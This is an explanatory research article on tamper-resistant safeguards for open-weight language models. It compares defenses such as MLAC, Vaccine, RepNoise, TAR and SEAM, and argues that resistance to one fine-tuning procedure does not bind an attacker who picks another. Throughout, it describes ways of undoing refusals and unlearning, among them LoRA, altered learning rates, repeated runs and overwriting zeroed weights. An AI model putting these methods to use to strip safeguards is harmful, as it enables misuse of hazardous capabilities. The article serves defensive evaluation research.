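# Why defenses tied to one training procedure cannot bind an attacker who chooses the procedure

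## What it means to defend weights that others can change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and a short run is often enough to undo the developer's work. In the past few years, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to alter a model in advance so that this later training fails. A model released with such an alteration is a defended model, and the same model without it is its undefended counterpart. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone with the weights changes them.

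### How training changes a model

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, most of which sit in large tables called matrices. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the usual loss for that token is about 0.69. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6.

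Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use one whose output is simply its weight θ, whatever the input. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer, so the gradient is θ − y. Suppose θ starts at 0, the correct answer is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss is 0.5 and the gradient is −1. One step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient:

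new θ = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1

The loss is now ½(0.1 − 1)² = 0.405. Each further step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between θ and 1, and the loss falls below 0.05 after 11 steps in total. With a learning rate of 0.5, this takes 2 steps. With a learning rate of 2.5, the first step overshoots to θ = 2.5 and raises the loss to 1.125, and each later step raises it further.

If the correct answer in this toy example stands for an ability that a defender has suppressed, then 11 and 2 are recovery times, meaning the number of updates a given training procedure takes to bring the ability back to a set level. Both procedures started from the same weight, so recovery time depends on the training procedure as well as the model.

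Unlike the toy, real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is also often more elaborate than the toy's plain subtraction. Some optimizers carry over part of the previous steps (momentum), and the popular Adam also adjusts the step for each weight based on that weight's past gradients. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, at a small fraction of the cost.

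Fine-tuning does not require training every weight. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. With B at 4,000 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,000, anyone, including an attacker, trains only 64,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

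The saving brings little loss of quality. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, found in experiments that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Settings that suit one training method may therefore suit another poorly, which matters when a defender chooses which attacks to test.

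### Abilities withheld and abilities removed

A refusal safeguard is training that makes a model decline a request it could fulfill, while the ability stays in the weights. Llama-2 is a well-known case. In his talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Mantas Mazeika (2024) of the Center for AI Safety recalled that the model's safeguards held up well against adversarial prompts, but that a couple of steps of fine-tuning stripped them, he thought within a week of its release.

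Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge or an ability that a model already has, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still cannot use either. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning hazardous knowledge for this reason.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of removal that are both called unlearning. One is to undo the effect of particular training examples, such as one person's records. A model that has lost ten documents about a pathogen this way may still know their content, because a thousand others taught it the same thing. The other, which is the only one they would call unlearning, is to make a model behave as if its training had never included any instance of a given behavior. Safety needs this second kind, which is harder to check because developers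 can rarely list every passage in a training set that bears on, for example, virology.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. By their strict criterion, successfully unlearning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 should leave the same weights as if it had been founded in 1949. To approximate this criterion, they gathered facts that give little help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. For every method they tried on knowledge from pretraining, accuracy on those others recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model those answers, so most of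 them must have still been in the weights. This inference is clearest for dates, since questions about hazardous science overlap more and had to be filtered first.

Sometimes the knowledge comes back without any training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing certain key words in the prompt, without changing the weights, recovered about twice as much "forgotten" knowledge as randomly sampling the model's answers.

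What an attacker needs depends on the kind of safeguard. Against refusals, or unlearning that only hides knowledge, the attacker may only need to disrupt whatever hides it. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker must supply it from data or from another model that still has it.

### What the attacker holds and wants

A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic and went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall the copies that people already have. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users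 can switch them off. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that guard models that screen inputs and outputs do not prevent changes to the weights.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defenses that act during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, need a provider who controls the fine-tuning. A developer who releases open weights can therefore build in defenses only before release.

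*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model in which the defender acts once and the attacker controls every later update. The attacker sees all the weights and chooses the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. These choices, together with which parameters to train, which weights to start from and how much to spend, make up an attack procedure. The attacker can pick the procedure after studying the defended model.

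No defense can work unless the attacker's compute is limited. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker will use much less compute than it took to pretrain the model, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards from the start. Where to set the limit below that level is a matter of judgment. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, but an attacker who can run 500 steps could probably run 5,000. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and they expect tamper resistance at most to make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

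Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. A defender can therefore succeed by preventing either one. Some defenses try to keep the harmful behavior from returning, and others let it return but make the model's other abilities collapse with it. People can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals too.

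### How researchers score an attack

Publishing a list of dangerous questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous, so researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. One early version had 4,157 questions. The later version has 3,668, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

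To check that the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring, but it still only tests multiple-choice answers. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

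Unlearning is supposed to push WMDP accuracy toward chance while preserving the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues' method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although accuracy dropped sharply on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security.

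Such figures describe the model at release. Tamirisa and colleagues applied an unlearning method named RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP biology from 70.5% to 31.2%. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy averaged 64.9%, and this is the figure that matters for tamper resistance.

Refusal safeguards need a different measure, because they concern whether the model will help with a harmful request. Researchers give the model harmful requests and have a second model grade the replies. StrongREJECT, a common grader, assigns a score from 0 to 1 based on whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. Researchers also use HarmBench, a set of test requests, to measure the share of attacks that succeed. Such measures agree only partly, so a small difference between two defenses on one measure is weak evidence that one defense is better. Across tampered models,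 Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 between changes in StrongREJECT scores and changes in scores on three other harmfulness tests.

Evaluators need to measure general capability both at release and after an attack. The measurement at release shows how much the defense has reduced the model's usefulness to ordinary users. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting the weights with random noise would give excellent tamper resistance but a useless model. The measurement after the attack shows how capable the attacker's model is. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and selected for harmfulness alone, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT, but it had lost most of the competence that would make its help useful. They therefore count only attacks that lower the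 model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

A collapsed model is a win for the defender, but only for that run. The attacker still has the original weights and can start again with gentler settings or stop earlier. To allow for this, Hossain and colleagues try 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model and report the most harmful result that stays within the capability limit.

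### One procedure and many

Most published defenses have faced a narrower test. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen of them and found that evaluations commonly model the attacker as a fixed run of supervised fine-tuning, with a prescribed loss, optimizer, amount of data and range of settings. A long recovery time in such a test shows resistance to that run. A claim about attackers in general has to hold for a whole attack family, meaning every procedure the defender promises to resist, and whether it holds depends on the fastest successful procedure in that family.

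A defense that stops one way of training could stop the attacker if every other way were slower or ruined the model, but there are many others to rule out. An attacker can change the optimizer or its settings, rewrite the network so that it gives the same outputs but trains differently, or replace layers and add new modules. They can also search for better weights without gradients, transplant weights from an undefended model, or train a new student model to copy an existing model's outputs.

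## How current defenses build a particular attacker into the model

To make a model resist later training, a defender needs an attack to train against. The real attack comes only after release, so the defender builds a substitute into the training objective, such as an assumed limit on how much the attack will change the model or a short simulation of the attack. Much of the dispute over these defenses is about how well resistance to the substitute carries over to other attacks.

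### Self-destructing models

The idea began with Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a released model to give an attacker no head start on a harmful task, so that training from random weights would work just as well. They measure the head start as

gain(θ) = max over f in F of M(f(θ, D)) − max over f in F of M(f(θ_random, D))

Here θ is the released weights, θ_random is random weights, and D is the attacker's training examples. Each f is a way of adapting a model to those examples, and M is the adapted model's score on the harmful task. The maximum is over the attack family F, meaning the attacker tries every f in F and keeps the best result. A perfect defense reduces the gain to zero or below.

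Nobody can train against every procedure in F, so meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) samples attacks from a smaller proxy set. In practice, these attacks were fine-tuning runs of K steps with the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate that MLAC tuned in the attacker's favor. MLAC alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the harmful task. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a model that is worse at the harmful task, while keeping the original good at a desired task.

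Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small version of BERT, an early language model. They wanted it to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender, and they replaced the pronouns to make gender harder to identify. Even after trying 50 combinations of settings, an attacker did about as well with the defended model as with a random one. Simulating 16 steps was enough to produce this result, although the attackers trained for up to 1,000. With no simulated steps, the defense had no effect after fine-tuning.

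All of these attackers used ordinary fine-tuning, with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and frozen layers. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could reset parts of the network to recover the harmful task, and left added modules to future work. So the first paper in this line already defined a broader family of attackers than it trained against.

### Four loss templates

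In their survey of fifteen defenses, Zloczower and colleagues found four templates for the training objective. Each starts from an ordinary alignment loss:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, and L_c is low when it does well on benign ones. The templates differ in what they add to represent the attacker. Of the fifteen defenses, six use a bounded perturbation, one purges harmful representations, five simulate an attack, two tie harmful performance to benign performance, and one, KT-IPA, combines purging with simulation.

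The templates simplify the real methods. For example, the published objectives of Vaccine and SEAM, both discussed below, have no separate loss on benign tasks. The sorting is also inconsistent in places. The survey's table lists a defense called AntiDote under bounded perturbations, but its text discusses it under simulated attacks.

### A bounded shift

The first template is

L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

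where δ is a disturbance to the model, Δ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, and λ sets the weight of the benign loss. The maximum picks out the disturbance that damages alignment most, and training looks for weights that stay aligned in spite of it. The attacker in this formula is anything that moves the model no further than Δ permits.

While some defenses disturb the weights, Vaccine, by Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), disturbs the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. When that data included harmful examples, they saw the activations on safety prompts drift, and they suspected that this drift made the models stop refusing harmful requests.

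Vaccine trains on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and it runs each batch through the model twice. The first run gives the gradient g_l, which shows how the loss would change with the activations at layer l. From this, Vaccine computes a disturbance for each layer:

ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together and ρ is the total size of the disturbance. Suppose a toy network has two layers with one activation each, and the gradients are 3 and 4. Then ‖g‖ is 5, and with ρ = 2 the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6. The second run adds these to the layers' outputs, and the defender updates the weights using the gradient from that disturbed run. The extra run roughly doubles the training time. A successor, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), saves memory by disturbing only selected layers.

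This procedure represents the attacker by a single number, ρ. It uses no harmful answers and specifies neither the attacker's optimizer nor the number of steps. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 cut the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also cut accuracy on the customer's own task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

Vaccine's benefit shrank as the share of harmful data grew. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 42.8% of the Vaccine model's answers were unsafe, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful data, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider's screening would more easily catch data with that much harmful content. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, but not for open weights, which an attacker can fine-tune without a provider screening the data.

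### Activations turned into noise

The second template targets what the model computes when it reads harmful text:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful prompts and answers, and L_h is the model's loss on those answers. The minus sign means training raises this loss. R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the activations on D_h, and α and β weight the two terms.

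Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced the main example, RepNoise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a move from keeping outputs safe to eliminating the information behind harmful ones. RepNoise trains on pairs of texts in which the same harmful question has a safe answer and a harmful one. Each training step does three things:

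- It lowers the loss on the safe answer, to preserve the model's other abilities.
- It raises the loss on the harmful answer, measured at every layer.
- It pushes each layer's activations on the harmful answer toward random noise, using a statistic that compares two sets of samples. It skips the words of the question, which both texts share.

RepNoise's protection depends on the noise. After the strongest attack in the main tests, a Llama-2 model trained only to raise the harmful loss had a harmfulness score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model and 0.12 for the RepNoise model. The protection also depends on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during the defense, a weak attack brought the score back to 0.73, compared with 0.08 for the full method.

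RepNoise assumes a particular attacker in both its data and the theory behind its loss. Rosati and colleagues count a defense as successful if an attack needs more training steps than the attacker can run. To find a way to increase that number, they model the attack as a path of gradient descent from the released weights to weights with a low harmful loss. A path is less likely if the loss has further to fall or if the gradients along the path make it harder to follow. They argue that removing information from the activations makes such paths least likely. The argument leaves out the randomness of training and treats another term as constant, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee a number of steps. It also doesn't cover an attacker who changes weights without following gradients.

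RepNoise kept the harmfulness score at or below 0.13 in six attacks that varied the learning rate and the amount of data. In those attacks, the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker used. Leaving whole categories of harm out of the defender's training made little difference, but attacking with a different collection of harmful questions could break the defense. Rosati and colleagues also report that attackers can defeat RepNoise with higher learning rates and more data.

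### A rehearsed attack

The third template includes an attack explicitly:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a simulated attack using the harmful data D_h, θ′ is the model it produces, and R is a penalty on that model. R determines what the defense does. Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the resulting model to give a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, so that harmful training ruins the model.

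The best-known example for large language models is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues. Its objective is to minimize

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

E is the average over attacks drawn from a training set of attackers. L_TR is low when the safeguard survives the attack, as measured on the data D_TR. L_retain is low when the model keeps its abilities on the benign data D_retain, and the two λs are weights. To protect against hazardous knowledge, TAR first trains the model to map hazardous text to random activations. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

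1. Draw an attacker and let it fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At points along this run, measure L_TR on text the attacker has not trained on.
3. Compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, and apply it to the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, include the gradient of L_retain.

Step 3 is a shortcut, because tracing the exact effect of the original weights through 64 updates would take too much computation. Suppose a model has one weight, at 0, and the simulated attack moves it to 0.3, where the gradient of L_TR is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the defender moves the original weight from 0 to −0.2, and the next simulated attack starts there.

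The choice of L_TR mattered. MLAC had raised the attacker's loss directly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later ones. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore train the attacked model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary. A perfectly even spread gives a loss of ln(128,256), about 11.76. In one 1,000-step test on biology text, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. For refusals, they use a loss that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

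The biosecurity version trained against six attackers. All six updated every weight with the AdamW optimizer for 64 steps at one of two learning rates, and they differed mainly in their data. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the model against 26 attackers that varied in optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size and data. These attackers trained for 500 steps by default, and two used LoRA. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions were each tested against 24 attackers.

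| WMDP subject | Undefended accuracy | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Loss of general knowledge at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

On average, the attacks recovered little. General knowledge was measured on MMLU, excluding the subjects related to each hazard. The gains for refusals were smaller. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before tampering, they succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against the refusal-trained model (14.7%).

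These averages are less reassuring when the attacker can choose the best of the 26 attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. Robustness also depended on the length of the attack. In five 1,000-step runs that differed only in data order, the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for 500 steps and then varied from run to run. Later independent tests also overturned conclusions from the original evaluations of TAR and RepNoise.

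One experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows how closely resistance depended on which attacks were used in training. An attack that combined a stretch of benign text with a stretch of hazardous text had broken earlier versions of TAR. When training didn't include this kind of attack, the attack restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. When training did include it, accuracy after the same attack was 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that defenders can patch weaknesses one at a time, and the improvement in the average supports them, but the defender has to find each weakness before release.

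### Harmful learning tied to collapse

The fourth template has no simulated attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of benign examples, and L_couple is low when improving on D_h makes the model worse on D_c. One defense of this kind, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this behavior should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

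*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a defense that adds a coupling loss to training. This loss is the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and the gradient of the loss on benign ones. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. Training pushes it down so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss.

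For example, a model with two weights might have a harmful-loss gradient g_a = (2, 0) and a benign-loss gradient g_b = (−1, 1). An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × g_a from the weights, which moves them by (−0.2, 0). To a first approximation, the harmful loss falls by 0.4, making the model more harmful, and the benign loss rises by 0.2, making it less useful.

SEAM adds two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The other trains the model to refuse, which keeps it stable. Minimizing the cosine similarity exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues change the weights slightly, compute the gradients again and use the difference between the gradients as an estimate.

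On Llama-2, a weak attack raised harmfulness to 47.3% in the undefended model but to only 2.6% in the SEAM model. The strongest attack tested left the SEAM model with 0% harmfulness and an average accuracy of 26.6% on general tests, compared with 50.2% accuracy for the undefended model. When Wang and colleagues removed the coupling loss, the attacks left accuracy largely intact, which confirms that this loss causes the collapse in accuracy. They also varied the amount of data and the optimizer, and tried LoRA. None of these attacks produced a model with both harmfulness above 10% and accuracy above 30%, their threshold for a successful attack.

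The coupling is strongest against an attacker who follows the harmful gradient alone. In the two-weight example, moving the weights by (−0.1, −0.2) lowers the harmful loss by 0.2 and the benign loss by 0.1. A direction that lowers both losses exists whenever the two gradients are not exactly opposite, and an attacker who trains on both harmful and benign data may find it. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also held up when the attacker added a benign objective, but they leave attacks designed to keep the model's capabilities for future work.

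### The defenders' case

The researchers behind these methods mostly do not promise a permanent defense. Henderson and colleagues point out that other ways to control a released model also have gaps. Export controls on chips do little to stop small-scale fine-tuning, licenses need enforcement, and access agreements fail once weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. So they think it is worthwhile to increase the computing power, data and skill that misuse requires. Their concession about resetting layers fits this view, because an attacker who resets much of the network loses some of the expensive pretraining. They also warn against overconfidence and expect a back-and-forth in which attackers learn to overcome some of the techniques.

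Tamirisa and colleagues likewise say that tamper resistance makes attacks harder at first but that attackers can eventually get around it. They also see a legal reason to build it, because developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm and may be liable if malicious users can easily customize a model to cause such harm.

A defense can be useful without guaranteeing protection, but it must make attacks harder for the attackers who matter. If a defense makes ordinary fine-tuning take ten times as much effort, but another procedure works with the original amount, an attacker who knows the other procedure needs no extra effort. The defense may still stop people who only know how to run a standard fine-tuning script. Its value therefore depends on who the attackers are and what else they can do with the weights.

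All five methods assume the attacker starts from the released weights. The table shows what else their training objectives and the theory behind them assume about the attack procedure.

| Defense | Data | Attacker's objective | Optimizer | Trainable parameters | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Examples of one known harmful task | Lower the loss on that task | Adam, with a tuned learning rate | Existing weights and a new output layer | K steps; 16 were enough in tests |
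| Vaccine | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the layers stay in place | A shift in activations of size ρ |
| RepNoise | Harmful answers like the defender's | Predict those answers | Gradient descent | Existing weights | No set number of steps |
| TAR (biosecurity) | Hazardous biology text, sometimes combined with benign text | Predict the next token | AdamW, at two learning rates | All existing weights | 64 steps |
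| SEAM | Harmful answers like the defender's | Lower the harmful loss alone | Steps along the harmful gradient | All existing weights | A small step from the released weights |

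## The argument that released weights fix only a starting point

The five defenses compared above all make assumptions about the attacker's data, optimizer or budget. After release, nothing holds the attacker to these assumptions. Zloczower and colleagues make this their central objection: each defense protects against a finite model of the attacker, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. The objection rests on four premises:

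1. Releasing a model fixes its initial weights and leaves every later change to the attacker.
2. The attacker chooses the attack procedure after seeing those weights.
3. Recovery time depends on the procedure as well as on the starting weights.
4. For the defended model in question, the attacker can afford some procedure that produces a harmful and capable model.

The first three premises imply that a defense's resistance to one training procedure does not show that it would resist an attacker who can choose another. Concluding that a defense fails also requires the fourth premise.

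The first premise has exceptions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which proposed formal conditions for these defenses, mentions cryptographic methods that block unauthorized changes to the weights. But a model protected this way is no longer fully open-weight, because its users cannot freely change it.

The second premise is a standard assumption in computer security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain that evaluators assume an attacker who knows the system's design, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense. Many real attackers know less, but one skilled attacker can publish the altered weights for everyone else, so a defense that stops only unskilled attackers may not protect the model for long.

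The third premise follows from arithmetic. In the one-weight example at the start, recovery took 11 steps at one learning rate and 2 at another.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which is an empirical claim about a particular model. When Zloczower and colleagues simply trained for longer, harmfulness rose in all 72 of their runs on defended models. But one defense, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 throughout, and some other runs damaged the model's capability. Longer training alone does not establish the premise in those cases.

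### Reachable sets and recovery times

Let θ₀ be the released weights, F an attack family and B a budget. The reachable set is

R(θ₀, F, B) = all models that some procedure in F can produce from θ₀ at a cost of at most B

Let H be the set of models that are harmful and capable enough for the attacker's purpose. A defense holds against F and B if R and H have no model in common. (Training is partly random, so an exact statement would also give a probability.)

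Adding procedures to F or increasing B can enlarge the reachable set but never shrink it. If one LoRA run succeeds, the defense has therefore failed against every family that includes that run, at the same budget or any larger one. A failed attack supports only claims about that attack, so LoRA may still work even after ten runs of full fine-tuning fail.

In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define recovery time for a single procedure A:

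τ(θ₀; A) = the first step at which the average loss on the attacker's data is at most ε

Here ε is the level of loss that counts as recovery, and the average is over the randomness in the attack. If the average never gets that low, τ is infinite. The averaging can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose half of an attacker's runs bring the loss to 0 and the other half leave it at 1. The average is 0.5, so with ε = 0.1 the recovery time is infinite. But an attacker who runs the procedure five times and keeps the best result succeeds about 97% of the time. A defender who uses this definition should count running an attack repeatedly and keeping the best result as a separate procedure.

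A certificate is a proved lower bound on recovery time, which Rosati and colleagues base on some measurable property of the released model. A certificate for one procedure needs to hold only for that procedure. A certificate for a family has to satisfy

certificate ≤ the smallest τ(θ₀; A) over all A in F

Suppose full fine-tuning needs 4,000 updates to restore an ability, LoRA needs 900, and resetting one layer before training needs 30. A certificate that covers only full fine-tuning could guarantee that an attacker needs at least 4,000 updates. A certificate that covers all three procedures could guarantee no more than 30, and adding a fourth procedure could lower this limit but not raise it.

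These numbers also depend on what the defender counts. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates after any preparation, so resetting the layer adds nothing to the 30. They note that a certificate for compute would have to include the compute used in such preparation. The compute per update also differs between procedures, so 900 updates with one method can take less compute than 300 with another.

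Earlier definitions left out the choice of procedure. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines strong resistance as harmfulness never passing a set threshold, however long training continues, and weak resistance as harmfulness taking at least a given number of steps to pass it. Both definitions vary only the length of a supervised fine-tuning run. The paper does advise researchers to design attacks with knowledge of the defense, and it suggests using Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as the gradient, against guarantees that assume gradient-based attacks. But its framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, so a model can have strong resistance in this sense even if another procedure restores the harmful ability in one step.

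### A model that gradient descent cannot move

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is

f(x) = abx

where x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer y is x itself. Since x² = 1, the loss is the same for both inputs:

½(abx − x)² = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient with respect to a is (ab − 1)b, and with respect to b it is (ab − 1)a.

Suppose a defender wants to suppress this ability and trains the model to output zero. Rosati and colleagues point out that (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both achieve this perfectly. The two models' outputs are identical and contain no information about the correct answer, but the models respond very differently to training.

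At (0, 0), the loss is ½ and both gradients are zero, so gradient descent stays there at any learning rate. Small batches add no useful noise, because the gradient is zero for each example. Momentum has no earlier steps to carry over. Newton's method fails too, because it multiplies the zero gradient by a matrix. The recovery time is infinite for all these procedures.

Now suppose the attacker opens the file and changes b from 0 to 1. The output is still zero for every x, because a is still zero. But the gradient with respect to a is now (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

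new a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model is now at (1, 1), where the loss is zero, so one edit and one update have fully restored the ability. A small edit also works. If the attacker moves both weights to 0.1, 6 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 bring the loss below 0.05.

Even a certificate for a larger family of procedures may not cover such an edit. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves every output unchanged. An attacker limited to such rescaling and gradient descent still cannot leave (0, 0), because rescaling zero gives zero. A certificate for this family could correctly give an infinite recovery time even though an attacker could defeat the defense by overwriting b.

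Rosati and colleagues produced a similar effect with Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They froze the model and added a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Part of the classifier multiplies the model's activations by a fixed matrix, scaled by a number s, and then by a trainable matrix A. A started at zero, so the initial outputs were identical for every s. With the learning rate held constant, the median run reached 70% accuracy after 1 update at s = 1, after 51 at s = 0.05 and after 306 at s = 0.02. At s = 0.015 and below, no run reached 70% within 500 updates.

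For any s above zero, dividing the learning rate by s² removes the delay and reproduces the run at s = 1. At s = 0, the gradient on A vanishes and no learning rate helps. Rosati and colleagues caution that they do not claim resistance to unrestricted changes in the weights. An attacker could, for instance, replace the zeroed matrix to restore the gradient.

### Plateaus in real defenses

Some defenses look for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. The newest, BECON, combines two ways to slow an attack (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*).

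One is to give the harmful loss very uneven curvature. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For example, the loss

½(100u² + v²)

has curvature 100 along the weight u and 1 along v, so κ = 100. If the learning rate is above 0.02, gradient descent overshoots along u and diverges. At 0.01, v shrinks by only 1% per step, so reducing it from 1 to 0.1 takes 230 steps. Newton's method, which adjusts for the curvature in each direction, reaches the minimum in one step. The slowness comes from using plain gradient descent on this loss.

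Earlier work justified this approach with a standard result for gradient descent on losses that curve upward in every direction:

(distance to the best weights after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (initial distance)²

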